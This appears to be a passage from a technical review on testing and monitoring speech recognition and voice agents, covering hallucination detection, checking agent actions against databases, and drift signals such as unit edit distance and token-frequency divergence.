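For recordings with speech, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) detects hallucinations without a human transcript by looking for a run of six or more repeated tokens, or for text where a separate speech detector finds no speech. Among 8,000 clips from each of several collections, it found such failures in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of YouTube videos with heavy background noise, compared with 2.9% for meetings with distant microphones and 0.4% for podcasts and videos cut to the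 speech. A test on such trimmed recordings would therefore miss nearly all of these failures. These checks don't catch a fluent invented sentence in the middle of real speech, for which the tester still needs a correct transcript.

If a voice agent can take actions, the tester has to check the database as well as the conversation. Sometimes the right response to a sound is to do nothing, and *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) warns that silence alone doesn't prove the agent did nothing. For example, it may have placed an order without speaking.

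A system that passes all of these tests may still be vulnerable to sounds crafted to mislead it. Zhang, Mi and colleagues found that tolerance of random noise does not guarantee resistance to such sounds.

### Watching the system in use

Developers can't calculate unit edit distance (UED) on live speech because they have no clean copy of what users say. Instead, they can play a fixed set of test sentences through a speaker in the real setting every week and compare the tokens with those from the first week. A rise in UED would reveal a blocked microphone or a change of codec. For a system with continuous features, they can track WER on the same sentences.

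A developer can compare how often each token occurs in live traffic with how often it occurs in good recordings, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure the difference. There is little evidence for this signal. When Park and colleagues added everyday noise at 0 dB, the divergence tracked the naturalness of the reconstructed speech across twelve codecs, but its correlation with transcription errors was only −0.14. They tested no milder noise, so the right threshold for an alarm is unknown.

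The measurement also needs a lot of speech. Park and colleagues used about 423,000 tokens for each comparison, after merging repeats. That is at least 2.3 hours of speech at 50 tokens a second, or 9.4 hours at 12.5, so the measurement could reveal a fault across a whole call centre but not in a single call. A shift may also reflect only a change in who is calling or what they are calling about.

Repeated text and text produced when there is no speech are probably better signals for everyday monitoring. They work for both input forms, and each identifies a specific recording that a person can check. Counting how often users repeat themselves or correct the system would also help detect failures that produce fluent but wrong transcripts.
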